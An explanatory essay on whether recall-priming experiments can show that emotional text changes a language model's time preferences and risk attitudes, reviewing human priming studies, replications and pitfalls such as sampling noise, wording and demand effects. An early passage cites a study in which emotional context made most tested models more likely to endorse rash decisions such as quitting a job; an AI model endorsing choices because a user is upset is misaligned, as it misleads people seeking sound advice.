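# Can recall-priming experiments show whether emotional text shifts a language model's time preferences and risk attitudes?

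## The question, and the terms it needs

Recall priming is an experimental method in psychology and economics. Just before a measurement, researchers ask randomly chosen participants to recall an event, often a frightening or painful one, while the others recall something neutral. Economists have used it to study how people choose between money now and money later, or between a sure payoff and a gamble. Researchers can easily try a rough equivalent on a language model by supplying the event as text, since the model has no past event to recall.

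In one such trial, a researcher might give a model a short story about a woman alone at night who hears someone on the stairs, then offer it a choice between 50 dollars now and 80 dollars in a month. The model might pick the 80 dollars without the story and the 50 dollars with it. That change alone isn't enough to show that the story frightened the model and that fear made it impatient, even though that is roughly how we would describe a person who did the same. The model might have picked the 50 dollars on a second try without the story. The story might also have worked as a hint about what sort of character was supposed to be answering. And it isn't obvious that a program that has no expenses and doesn't have to wait out the month has any preference about waiting.

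People who evaluate models need to know whether a score for patience or caution describes the model or just the text before the question. People who take advice from models often ask for it when they are upset. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), emotional context made five of six commercial models, all but Claude Opus, more likely to endorse premature decisions such as quitting a job to write full time.

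### Time preference and risk attitude

Time preference is how much less someone values a payoff because it comes later. Economists measure it by finding two payments that a person values equally, such as 50 dollars now and 60 dollars in a month. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) defines the required rate of return as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later amount to the earlier one. In this example, that is ln(60/50) = 0.182, or about 18 percent for the month.

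Deriving a discount rate from this indifference requires a theory. In the standard one, satisfaction *t* months from now counts δ^t times as much as the same satisfaction today, where δ is the discount factor, and the monthly discount rate is −ln δ. If satisfaction is proportional to money, and the person spends the money on the day it arrives, then indifference means 50 = δ × 60, so δ = 0.833 and the discount rate is again 18 percent.

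Both of those conditions matter, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the required return does not necessarily reflect a preference. Someone with an overdue electricity bill may take the 50 dollars even if she is patient by temperament. If each extra dollar brings a little less satisfaction than the one before, the calculation also overstates how heavily she discounts the future.

Risk attitude describes how large a sure payoff someone would accept in place of a gamble, compared with the gamble's expected value, which is its average payoff over many plays. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) offered 452 people in Germany a lottery with a 50 percent chance of 300 euros and otherwise nothing, which has an expected value of 150 euros. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure sum she finds exactly as good as the lottery, and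 the median in this sample was 80 euros. The median participant would therefore give up 70 euros of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call this risk aversion, and 78 percent of the sample showed it.

The researchers inferred each participant's certainty equivalent from a price list, a series of choices in which one option improves step by step. Each of the 20 rows offered a choice between the same lottery and a sure payment, which started at 0 euros and rose by 10 euros a row to 190. Nearly everyone prefers the lottery to nothing, and most people change to the sure payment at some row, called the switch point. Someone who chooses the lottery over 70 euros but not over 80 has a certainty equivalent between those amounts, so the list can only be as precise as its steps. To measure time preference, the researchers offered 100 euros today or a larger sum in twelve months, and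 each row added 2.5 percentage points to the annual return.

The list itself can affect what people choose. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland) found that online workers chose the risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list. This is tolerable in a priming experiment as long as both groups face the same list, but it makes the measured level of a preference less trustworthy than a difference between groups.

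The size of the steps turns out to matter a good deal for language models. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between 100 dollars now and a larger sum later. The annual interest rates that best fitted the models' choices ran from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 11.4 percent a year, 50 dollars now is worth about 50.48 dollars in a month. The 80 dollars in the opening example are nowhere near that. Turning them down implies a required return of at least 47 percent *a month*, so a story could multiply such a model's discount rate by forty and the answer would still be 80. If the answer does flip, the implied change in time preference is so enormous that some other explanation starts to look like the better bet. A list meant to catch a modest shift would need steps of a few cents just above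 50 dollars. (The models might of course behave differently when the question is what they would take for themselves.)

### Emotion with another cause

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between integral and incidental emotions. An integral emotion arises from the choice itself, as when someone feels anxious about losing a gamble and takes the safer option. That may be sensible. An incidental emotion has a cause unrelated to the decision. In the paper's example, a woman grieving for her dog has to choose between 50 dollars now and 100 dollars in a month. Her grief has nothing to do with the money, but Lerner and colleagues expect it to make the immediate reward more attractive to her.

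The classic demonstration is a 1983 experiment by Johnson and Tversky, described by Lerner and colleagues. Participants read newspaper stories designed to put them in a good or bad mood and then estimated how many people die of various causes. Those who read the grim stories gave more pessimistic estimates, and it made no difference whether the story resembled the cause of death. The result therefore looks like an effect of mood. If a story about a fire had raised only the estimates for fires, readers might simply have learned something about fires.

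The specific unpleasant emotion a text induces also matters. In work by Lerner and Keltner, fearful people made pessimistic judgments about future events and angry people made optimistic ones. Knowing only that a prime is "negative" is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

Recall-priming experiments are usually meant to test the effects of incidental emotion, so the prime must carry no information about the choice, which is hard to achieve. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a disaster scenario moved DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini toward immediate rewards. But money today is worth more than money next month to somebody in the middle of a disaster, so the shift could come from reading the scenario correctly rather than from emotion.

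### What one needs to know about the models

A model's context window is the text it can use when producing its next words. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Placing emotional text in the window is in-context priming. The story is still there, word for word, when the model answers the question about money.

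At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then samples, meaning that it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how evenly the probability is spread, because a token with score *s* gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T). If the model gives "80" a probability of 90 percent and "50" a probability of 10 percent at *T* = 1, the same scores give 75 and 25 percent at *T* = 2. When *T* is near zero, the software draws the highest-scoring token almost every time. Since a single run at ordinary temperatures provides little evidence, Fish and colleagues put each question to each model 20 times. They swapped the order of the options in half of the runs in case a model favoured whichever came first.

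Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, and probably gives it much of its usual caution about money. The same experiment needs different wording for the two kinds of model. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the chat models saw two options and a question asking which they chose, whereas the base model got an unfinished sentence that began "Between these two options, I would choose". In one task, the wording also changed from "you are about to pick" a shape to "I am about to pick" one. A difference between a base and a post-trained model could therefore come from the training or from the wording.

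Finally, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context window, and the final answer depends on it. In the opening example, it might include the arithmetic (30 dollars on top of 50 is a 60 percent gain in a month), which would leave the story little influence on the choice. It might equally mention the footsteps on the stairs again, which could renew the story's influence. A result from a model that answers immediately may therefore not hold for the same model with reasoning switched on.

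### The inference in four premises

To get from "the answer changed after the story" to "emotional text shifts the model's time preference or risk attitude", one needs all of the following:

1. The researcher assigns the prime (the story, or whatever else comes before the choice) independently of everything else that affects the answer.
2. The prime acts through its emotional character and not through its other features.
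3. The answers measure a time preference or a risk attitude.
4. The difference in answers is a shift in that preference and not in noise.

An experiment that meets only some of these conditions can still establish something. With independent assignment and enough runs to rule out chance, it can show that the text changed the pattern of answers, which is useful to anyone who deploys the model. Showing that the text's emotional character caused the change would be more interesting, and that finding would stand even if the answers measured something other than patience.

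In experiments with people, researchers handle assignment by randomising. Anderberg, Cassidy and colleagues (2025), in *Intimate partner violence and women's economic preferences*, randomly chose which women in Ethiopia would answer questions about a partner's violence before a paid price list, and an earlier experiment in Afghanistan paired frightening memories with choices about risk. With a model, this premise should be the easiest to satisfy, because the researcher writes the entire prompt and can run it with and without the story as often as the budget allows. But it fails if a careless researcher always puts the 50 dollars first in the prompts with the story and second in the others, because the comparison then mixes the effect of the story with the effect of the order.

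Random assignment does not separate a story's emotion from its length, vocabulary, genre or what it implies about who is speaking. Many kinds of unemotional context also change models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when cues framed the purchase as a pleasure as when they framed it as routine. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by 36 percent, and emotion is an unlikely explanation for that. Results could also reflect a demand effect, where answers change because the subject guesses what the experimenter wants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* told the model that it was a participant in a decision-making study. If the model's training text included many write-ups of such studies, it could produce the expected result from those.

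Whether the answers measure a preference depends partly on whether they have consequences for the chooser. Dohmen and colleagues gave each participant a one-in-seven chance of real payment according to a randomly drawn row, so a careless answer could cost a participant money. A model's answer is a stated preference, because the choice has no real consequences for the model. Fish and colleagues avoid some of this problem by asking the model to choose for a user, but their wording measures something closer to financial advice than to the model's own patience.

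Noise is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because it can look like a shift in one direction. Suppose a model picks the 80 dollars in every run without the story. The story doesn't change any preference the model has, but it makes the output more erratic, so that one answer in five becomes a coin toss. On average, half of those tosses land on the 50 dollars, so the share of patient answers drops from 100 percent to 90, which looks like a small increase in impatience. More runs would only confirm the drop, because added randomness can only lower a share that starts at 100 percent.

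## How recall priming is done with people

Researchers studying how violence affects people's preferences cannot randomly choose who suffers it. They can compare victims with other people, but the two groups usually also differ in things like income and where they live. Recall priming instead randomises when people are reminded of violence. For example, a randomly chosen half of the women in a survey might answer questions about violence before they make choices about money, while the other half answer them afterwards. Women with exposure, meaning those who have lived through the kind of event the questions ask about, should then be about equally common in both halves. If the halves choose differently by more than chance would explain, the cause is that one half had just answered the questions.

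### Two experiments in Ethiopia

Anderberg and colleagues used this design with 263 women in towns that depend on factory work, and again with 1,666 women from poor rural households. The randomly chosen recall group answered 18 questions about violence by a partner, taken from standard international surveys. Eight were about emotional violence, such as whether her partner humiliates her in front of others or tries to limit her contact with her family, and the rest were about physical and sexual violence. Interviewers also asked how often these things had happened and whether she had been injured.

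The other women made small talk for about the same length of time. They described a favourite piece of clothing, a festive family meal, and how they would celebrate their favourite holiday.

Every woman then completed a price list, choosing on each row between 50 Birr (about half a US dollar) on an earlier date and another amount on a later date. The later amount rose from 30 to 200 Birr in the urban experiment and from 1 to 250 Birr in the rural one. She did this for two pairs of dates. In the "near frame" the earlier payment was one to three days away, and in the "far frame" it was 14 days away. The later payment came about two weeks after the earlier one in the urban experiment and one week after it in the rural one. A random draw could turn one of her choices into a real payment.

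The researchers recorded the later amount at which each woman first gave up the 50 Birr. A woman who gives it up at 100 Birr is more impatient than one who gives it up at 80, because she needs more money to wait. The small-talk group gave it up at about 89 Birr on average in both frames.

The interviewers waited until then to ask the small-talk group the violence questions, because asking earlier would have reminded the control group of violence too. They still had to ask because the analysis depends on knowing which of those women had been exposed.

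### Why the exposed women matter most

Most of the women had no recent violence to recall. In the small-talk groups, 56 percent of urban women reported some in the past three months, and 33 percent of rural women reported some in the past year. A simple average over everyone would therefore dilute any effect of remembering. Anderberg and colleagues instead estimated this equation:

Y = α + βT + θV + φ(T × V) + controls + ε

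Here Y is a woman's switch point, T is 1 if she answered the violence questions first and 0 if she made small talk, and V is 1 if she reported recent violence and 0 if she did not. The controls account for which experiment she was in and for the subgroups within which the researchers randomised. The effect of the questions is β for a woman who reported no recent violence and β + φ for a woman who did. The quantity of interest is β + φ.

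Comparing β with β + φ helps separate the effect of remembering violence from the effect of the questions' wording. Questions about a violent partner bring up a disturbing subject and give all respondents a hint of what the study is about, but only exposed women have an event of their own to remember. If the questions change exposed women's choices and not those of unexposed women, the wording alone is an unlikely explanation.

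For recent emotional violence in the far frame, the estimates imply the following average switch points, in Birr relative to women without such violence who made small talk.

| | Small talk first | Violence questions first | Effect of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recent emotional violence | 0 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Recent emotional violence | −9.0 | +1.8 | +10.9 |

The effect of 10.9 Birr has a p-value of 0.041, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time if the questions had no effect. In the near frame, the effect was 8.5 Birr (p = 0.14). For violence of any kind, it was 8.3 Birr in the far frame (p = 0.099) and 5.3 Birr in the near frame (p = 0.33). For physical or sexual violence, the estimates had the opposite sign, at −0.4 Birr in the far frame and −10.0 Birr in the near frame, but neither was statistically significant. The questions had no significant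 effect on unexposed women in any version of the analysis.

One of the six estimates for exposed women is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. This is some evidence that recall has an effect, but not much. Oddly, the physical violence questions had no significant effect, though one might expect them to bring back the most frightening memories.

In the bottom row of the table, among women who had only made small talk, those with recent emotional violence were more patient than those without, by 9.0 Birr. The violence questions brought them roughly level with unexposed women who had made small talk. This is also puzzling, because if living with emotional violence simply made women impatient, one would expect some sign of it without a reminder. The comparison isn't randomised, and women with and without abusive partners may differ in many other ways, so it can't settle much. But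 it does raise a doubt about whether the small talk was neutral. Talking about clothes and holidays is pleasant, and planning a celebration involves thinking ahead. The experiment can't show whether recall made exposed women less patient or the small talk made them more patient.

Suppose a woman's switch point rises from 88.6 to 99.5 Birr for a delay of 14 days. Her required return then rises from (88.6/50)^(1/14) − 1, or about 4.2 percent a day, to about 5.0 percent. This is only an illustration, because it treats averages as if they belonged to one person, and most of the women faced a delay of seven days, for which the same amounts imply 8.5 and 10.3 percent. Compounded for a year, even 4.2 percent a day would multiply a sum about three million times. People don't plan their lives around such rates, so the level of these numbers must reflect something besides patience. The difference between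 the groups is easier to defend, but it depends somewhat on the unit. When the researchers computed a daily rate for each woman and compared those rates, the effect of recalling emotional violence in the far frame was 0.9 percentage points and its p-value rose to 0.091.

They also repeated the analysis for women who had ever experienced violence, and found no significant effect. They suggest this is because older memories are harder to recall or less vivid. That is plausible, but we would see the same pattern if the result for recent violence were partly due to chance.

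Recall also did not significantly change the women's risk attitudes or their ability to repeat a string of digits. Anderberg and colleagues registered risk preferences, time preferences and cognitive function as primary outcomes of the rural experiment, and only time preferences changed significantly. They filed the registration in July 2024, about six months after the last interviews, so it protects less against choosing the analysis to suit the data than a plan filed in advance would.

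### What else could have raised the switch point

Anderberg and colleagues discuss several other explanations. A woman may take the earlier payment without being impatient if she doubts that the researchers will pay, or if she doesn't want money to arrive while a violent partner is around. The researchers reply that every payment was in the future, that the women received a signed IOU, and that the effect was clearest in the far frame, where even the earlier payment was two weeks away.

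This is a good answer to general distrust, which random assignment should spread evenly over both groups anyway. I think it is less convincing about the partner.

A woman who has just described how a man controls her may be less sure that she could collect and keep a payment the later it is due. That doubt would also raise her switch point in the far frame, because she would ask for more to make up for what she expects to lose. The reminder would then be giving her information relevant to the choice.

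If lack of cash explained the result, the effect should be smaller among women who had money. Among 139 urban women interviewed after payday, recalling emotional violence raised the far-frame switch point of exposed women by 38.5 Birr (p = 0.031). Among 581 rural women whose households belonged to groups receiving a cash transfer, the effect was 11.3 Birr (p = 0.17). Both samples are small and noisy, but neither estimate is smaller than the whole-sample estimate, which counts against the cash explanation.

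Recalling violence may also not have the same effect as living with it. To test this, the researchers used two programmes that had reduced partner violence, a cash transfer in Kenya and a course of psychotherapy in Ethiopia. Villages had been randomly assigned to take part, so the researchers could check whether women became more patient where violence fell. In Kenya, a reduction of one type of violent act was associated with an increase in patience of about 9 Kenyan shillings in the near frame, against a control average of 45 (p = 0.088). The psychotherapy estimates were in the same direction but very imprecise. The method is valid only if the programmes changed patience solely by reducing violence, and a cash transfer could change it in other ways. The Kenyan programme also reduced mainly physical and sexual violence, the kind for which recall had no effect in Ethiopia, so I would not say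 that the two sets of results confirm each other.

 

The order of the questions creates a further problem. Women in the recall group reported violence before the price list, while women in the small-talk group reported it afterwards, when they may have trusted the interviewer more. In the urban experiment, 46 percent of the recall group reported recent violence, against 56 percent of the small-talk group. The gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.11), but if it is real, it could bias the comparison. For example, 46 in every 100 women might report violence whenever they are asked and have an average switch point of 90 Birr, while another 10 might report it only after the price list and have an average of 60. Women who reported violence would then average 90 Birr in the recall group and about 85 in the small-talk group. The questions would appear to raise the switch point by about 5 Birr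 even if they had no effect.

Rahman, D'Exelle and Santana describe a plan for a similar experiment in Bangladesh in *Does recollecting IPV experiences change women's preferences?* (IPV stands for intimate partner violence). They say that the estimate for exposed women may be biased unless women report violence at the same rate in both groups. In the rural Ethiopian experiment, the rates were 34.0 and 33.4 percent. That experiment supplied about four-fifths of the women in the main analysis, so differences in reporting probably explain little of the combined result.

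Finally, Anderberg and colleagues attribute the effect to an emotional state, but they report no manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the prime produced the intended state. The questions may have made exposed women afraid, angry, ashamed or just tired. Rahman and colleagues planned to ask women how angry, fearful or anxious they felt after the violence questions and a short video of abuse. But their control group was to answer the same questions after the same video, so they would have no reports from women in an undisturbed state for comparison.

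### Fear and gambles in Afghanistan

Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014), in *Violence and Risk Preference*, avoided the reporting problem by measuring exposure from military records. They counted people as exposed if the records showed a successful attack within a kilometre of the local polling centre between 2002 and early 2010. Almost half the sample met this definition. The measure can't depend on when an interviewer asks about violence, but it is cruder, because someone may live near the site of an explosion without having been there at the time.

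In December 2010, interviewers asked a random third of participants to "describe one event in the past year that caused you fear or anxiety", giving illness, violence or losing a job as examples. Another third described a happy event, and the rest described any event they liked. The happy and neutral groups made similar choices, so the researchers combined them into one comparison group. This is some evidence that recalling a happy event can serve as a control condition, at least for choices about risk.

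The participants then answered two price lists about gambles. The stakes were hypothetical because the researchers thought it too dangerous for interviewers to carry large sums of money. These answers are therefore stated preferences, as a model's answers are.

On one list, people chose between 150 Afghanis for certain, about a day's wages, and a gamble that paid either 450 Afghanis or nothing. The chance of winning the 450 rose from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The other list replaced the certain 150 with equal chances of 450 and 150.

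Both lists measure how much a person values 150 Afghanis on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for 450. If she is indifferent between a sure 150 and a chance *q′* of 450, then 150 is worth *q′* to her. If she is indifferent between the equal gamble over 150 and 450 and a chance *q* of 450, then half the value of 150 plus half of 1 equals *q*, so 150 is worth (*q* − 0.5)/0.5. Both values are 1/3 for a person who cares only about average payoffs, and higher values mean more risk aversion. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, the two values must be equal.

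The average value of 150 Afghanis was 0.62 when the money was certain and 0.26 when it was part of a gamble. Callen and colleagues call this difference the certainty premium and interpret it as a special preference for certainty.

The main results cover 816 people who finished both lists and whose answers suggested they had understood them. Recalling fear changed almost nothing for people with no attack nearby. Among those who had one nearby, it lowered the value of 150 Afghanis by 0.04 in the list with the sure payment and by 0.10 in the list with two gambles, so the certainty premium rose by about 0.065. The extra effect in violent neighbourhoods was highly significant.

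Both values fell, so frightened people in violent neighbourhoods became more willing to gamble, even when they could have had the money for certain. The premium rose only because the other value fell further. The direction of this result is easy to misread, and later authors have described it in opposite ways. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2015), in *A History of Violence*, cite it as evidence that violence makes people more risk averse, while Anderberg and colleagues cite it as evidence that violence makes them more risk tolerant.

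Calculating the certainty premium involves dividing by 0.5, which doubles any movement in the list with two gambles, so someone who switches a little earlier in both lists will show a higher premium. Before that doubling, fear moved the switch point in violent neighbourhoods by about 4 percentage points in one list and 5 in the other, or roughly half a row in each. Sixty-three percent of participants switched at the same row in both lists, which by itself produces a large premium. Callen and colleagues attribute this to preferences and report that their results hold without these people. The economist Ferdinand Vieider has since argued that random choice can produce such a premium.

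As in Ethiopia, the experiment randomised the reminder but not the exposure. Recalling fear had a larger effect in violent neighbourhoods, but Callen and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between neighbourhoods could explain this. To check, they looked at failed attacks, such as bombs that soldiers found and cleared. If something about the places that insurgents target made residents sensitive to fear, failed attacks should predict the same response as successful ones. But among people who had recalled fear, a successful attack nearby was associated with a premium 0.066 higher, while a failed one was associated with almost no difference. This makes the violence itself a more plausible source of the sensitivity, though it can't rule out every other difference between neighbourhoods.

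Callen and colleagues didn't measure fear after the prime either. They relied on earlier American work, including a survey after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in which people who wrote about what frightened them reported more fear than people who wrote about anger or sadness. They also asked about expected attacks only before the prime. Recalling a frightening event may have changed what people expected to happen to them, and the experiment can't directly separate that from a change in how they felt about risk.

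### Imagined money problems in Uganda

Some primes ask people to imagine an event instead of remembering one. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological Effects of Poverty on Time Preferences*, asked 289 poor farmers in northern Uganda how they would cope with imaginary misfortunes. In the severe version of one scenario, hail destroys the whole crop. In the mild version, the harvest is nearly over and the hail destroys only a day's food for the family. Both groups thought about hail, crops and money, so the comparison is much closer than the one between partner violence and holidays.

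The farmers then divided time between watching videos and sorting beans, a job chosen to be tedious. At each of five exchange rates, they chose how many minutes of video, up to 45, to watch in an earlier session. The minutes they gave up would earn them video time a week later. They made these choices twice, and the researchers carried out one of them at random. Since nobody can buy food or repay a debt with minutes of video, a lack of cash shouldn't affect the answers.

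Farmers who had considered severe problems took 23.09 minutes early on average, compared with 21.34 minutes for the others. With statistical controls, the difference was 1.7 minutes (p = 0.04). The shift was modest but appeared at all five exchange rates.

Bartoš and colleagues came closer to a manipulation check than the other researchers. In their study, 22 percent of farmers expected to feel very anxious in the mild scenarios and 47 percent in the severe ones. But the farmers were predicting how they would feel if the hail came. Their ratings show that they understood the difference between the scenarios, but don't show whether they were anxious when they made their choices.

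The researchers checked attention more thoroughly. The farmers wore empty spectacle frames fitted with a small camera, which recorded how long they took and which options they looked at. The severe scenarios had no significant effect on either. Farmers given these scenarios made slightly more inconsistent choices (an average of 0.63 against 0.53), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Careless answering is therefore a less likely explanation here than in an experiment that records only the final choice.

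This is probably the most useful of the human experiments for comparison with language models, because the prime is a hypothetical situation described in words. It also provides the least evidence about memory. All the farmers were poor, and the scenarios may have worked by reminding them of money problems they already had. Without a group who had never had such problems, the experiment can't show whether imagining them would have been enough to produce the effect.

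### Exposure without a random reminder

Many researchers compare people who have lived through violence or disaster with people who haven't. Among the studies that Imas and colleagues review, some found that disasters made people more willing to take risks and others found that disasters made them less willing. People who move away after a disaster may differ from those who stay, and a comparison of survivors with their neighbours would then measure that difference along with any effect of the disaster.

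Imas and colleagues ran their own study at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for flour that was worth one bag on the first day it could be redeemed and one more bag each day after that, up to five. About half the customers, chosen at random, could redeem it immediately, and the others had to wait until the next day. About a third of the customers said they had been personally injured in the war.

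Among customers who could redeem the coupon immediately, 35 percent of the injured redeemed it right away for a single bag, the minimum, compared with 19 percent of the others (p = 0.01). Among those who had to wait a day, 11 percent of the injured and 8 percent of the others took the minimum, a difference too small to distinguish statistically. The wait was randomly assigned, so the study gives good evidence that waiting changed what people did. The injuries were not randomly assigned, but the researchers cite reports that armed groups in the region attacked people indiscriminately, and they controlled for factors such as property damage.

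Imas, Kuhn and Mironova first interpreted the result as present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. The published version of the research, *Waiting to Choose* (2022), focuses on the waiting period and concludes that present bias can't explain its effects. A separate article, *Evidence from a Field Study on Myopia and Waiting Periods*, reports the finding about violence. The customers' choices fit both interpretations, and it took further experiments to decide between them.

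All the customers in Bukavu filled in a detailed survey about their exposure to violence before they received the coupon, so the researchers had in effect primed everyone. This matters because in Afghanistan, living near an attack made no measurable difference to people who had not just recalled something frightening. The injured customers in Bukavu may have been impatient because of what the war had done to them, or because the survey had just reminded them of it. Giving a random half of the customers the survey after they had made their choice would have helped to separate these explanations.

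## How well the human results hold up

If a language model becomes less patient after reading a sad story, we can say it responded as a person would only if sad stories reliably make people less patient. But when researchers repeat priming experiments, they often fail to find the original effect.

### Patience

In *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, Tunney and Raybould (2022) repeated three experiments in which a prime had changed how people chose between sooner and later payments.

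Griskevicius and colleagues showed 168 people pictures of either an economic recession or nature. Among people who said they had grown up poor, those who saw the recession were less patient than those who saw nature. Among people from comfortable homes, those who saw the recession were more patient. Tunney and Raybould tested 238 people and found neither effect. In the half of the sample with poorer childhoods, people chose the later payment 37.6 percent of the time after recession pictures and 39.5 percent of the time after pictures of abundance. The standardised difference (the gap divided by the typical spread between individuals) is about 0.09, whereas earlier research had led them to expect 0.64. In the more comfortable half, people were less patient after the recession pictures, the reverse of the original result, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.074).

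This replication was fairly loose. The control pictures were different, none of the choices led to a real payment, and the earlier payment was available the same day instead of the next day as in the original study. A defender of the original could reasonably cite any of these differences.

The second repeat followed the original study more closely. Kelley and Schmeichel had asked people to write about their own death or about painful dental treatment, and those who wrote about death were more patient, with a standardised difference of 0.58. Among the 189 people in the new experiment, those who wrote about death were somewhat *less* patient, by about 0.25 on the same scale (p = 0.088), and a second questionnaire showed almost no difference. The answers about death were still more negative in tone. A sentiment analysis program classified 62 percent of them as negative and 87 percent of the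 answers about dentistry as neutral. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication, a 2021 experiment in which thoughts of death made people less patient.

The third effect did reappear. In an experiment first run by Bulley and colleagues, participants picked the five events most relevant to them from a list of ten. The events were pleasant for one group (a holiday, a birthday party), unpleasant for another (food poisoning, an assault by a stranger), and dull for the control group (using a pencil, leaning on a table). Participants then imagined one of their events as vividly as they could before each of 27 choices about money.

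Tunney and Raybould summarised each person's choices with a discount rate *k*, where a payment of *A* after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today. Compared with the control group, *k* was about 65 percent lower in the pleasant group and 68 percent lower in the unpleasant group (p < 0.001 for both). These percentages assume that the published logarithms are to base 10, which fits the size of the averages. If *k* falls from 0.01 to a third of that, 100 pounds due in a month is worth 91 pounds today instead of 77. The original experiment produced reductions of roughly 56 and 48 percent.

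But it is hard to call this an effect of emotion. Bulley and colleagues had predicted that imagining unpleasant events would make people less patient, but it made them more patient, as imagining pleasant events did. In the repeat, the unpleasant group didn't report significantly stronger emotions than the people imagining pencils (p = 0.062). Both successful groups pictured events in their own future, and they did so before every choice, whereas participants in the other two experiments were given the prime once, at the start.

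Results for other moods are also mixed. FORRT's *Happiness and Time Preference* lists a failed replication of a 2011 experiment on good moods and patience. FORRT's *Stuck in Time* lists a successful replication of an experiment in which people imagined losing income. But losing income is a good reason to want money sooner, so that result may not be due to emotion.

The best-known claim about a specific emotion and patience concerns sadness. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) found that the median sad participant would accept 13 to 34 percent less money than the median neutral participant to avoid a three-month wait. Disgusted participants were no more impatient than neutral ones, so the unpleasantness of sadness alone can't explain the effect. In a further experiment, sadness made people more eager to have something immediately without making them more impatient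 in general. If so, sadness should affect a choice between money today and money in three months much more than a choice between money in three months and money in six.

Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Does sadness bring myopia*, ran a similar experiment with 170 students in China, who watched either a sad family film or a documentary about penguins. The family film made its viewers sad. Each student then made 128 choices between an earlier and a later payment, five of which were drawn at random and paid. The sad group chose the later payment 37 percent of the time and the neutral group 40 percent (p = 0.014).

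That p-value comes from an analysis that treats all 21,760 choices as independent. Each student made 128 of them, and a patient student tends to be patient in all of hers, so the experiment contains much less information than 21,760 independent choices would. If the correlation between two choices by the same student were only 0.1, the correct standard error would be about 3.7 times as large and the p-value would be around 0.5. When Lei and colleagues estimated a discount rate for each student, they found no significant difference between the groups, and the sad group's average rate was very slightly lower. The experiment therefore gives the 2013 result little extra support.

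*I Feel Therefore I Decide* (2021) says its authors knew of no study on how fear affects choices over time. There is therefore no well-established human result to compare with the opening example of the frightening story and the 50 dollars.

### Fear, anger and gambles

Researchers have much more evidence about risk, but the results conflict. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) is the source of the standard claim that fearful people avoid risks and angry people seek them. It reported this pattern both in people who were fearful or angry by temperament and in people whose fear or anger the researchers had induced.

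Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated the first three of those experiments with 780 Americans in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. The results were uneven, and the reviewers' summary was titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, after the theory behind the original prediction. Because these three experiments were about temperament, even a complete success would have told us little about how a fright affects someone who is usually calm.

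*The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk* (Bartholomeyczik et al., 2022) combined 28 experiments that induced emotions. The effects differed between emotions, partly in the way the theory predicts, and they also varied between experiments on the same emotion. Whether the choices had financial consequences made no detectable difference. That would make it easier to compare people with models, but the researchers caution that small samples may have hidden such differences. If small studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished, the average effect in the published ones will be too large.

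A single large experiment with a plan fixed in advance avoids most of this. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports one with 7,000 people recruited online. The researchers used film clips to induce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, or sadness alone, and participants then made choices about risk for real money. A separate group rated the clips, which had large effects on the emotions they were meant to induce. The clips had no detectable effect on risk-taking, which didn't differ between the positive and negative conditions or between the emotional conditions and a control group that saw no clip.

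This is the best available evidence on whether a passing emotion changes risk attitudes, and it should count for more than several small positive results. It doesn't rule out an effect of stronger emotions, since remembering an attack near your home is presumably a different experience from watching a film clip on a laptop.

The intended emotion may also have contributed less to some of the older positive results than researchers assumed. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer showed 186 students a clip from *The Shining*, news footage about the disease BSE in British beef, or a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. The students then valued a 50 percent chance of winning 12 pounds and a lottery for the same prize with unknown odds.

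*The Shining* raised reported fear by about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8, but it lowered the average value of the first lottery by only 16 pence (p = 0.53). The BSE footage, which produced both fear and disgust, lowered the value of the first lottery by 48 pence (p = 0.074) and that of the lottery with unknown odds by 59 pence (p = 0.034). Nearly all of the drop after the BSE footage came from the men, who valued the two lotteries 91 and 118 pence lower. But there were only 86 men across the three groups, and for the first lottery the difference between the men's and women's responses was not significant at the 0.05 level.

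Masters and colleagues then checked whether the individuals who became more frightened also became more cautious. Among men who saw *The Shining* or the documentary, they did not. Lower valuations were instead associated with a loss of quiet, pleasant emotions such as calm. The sample is small for this sort of analysis, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, a prime can raise fear and change choices without the fear causing the change, so a manipulation check that finds more fear doesn't establish that fear was the cause.

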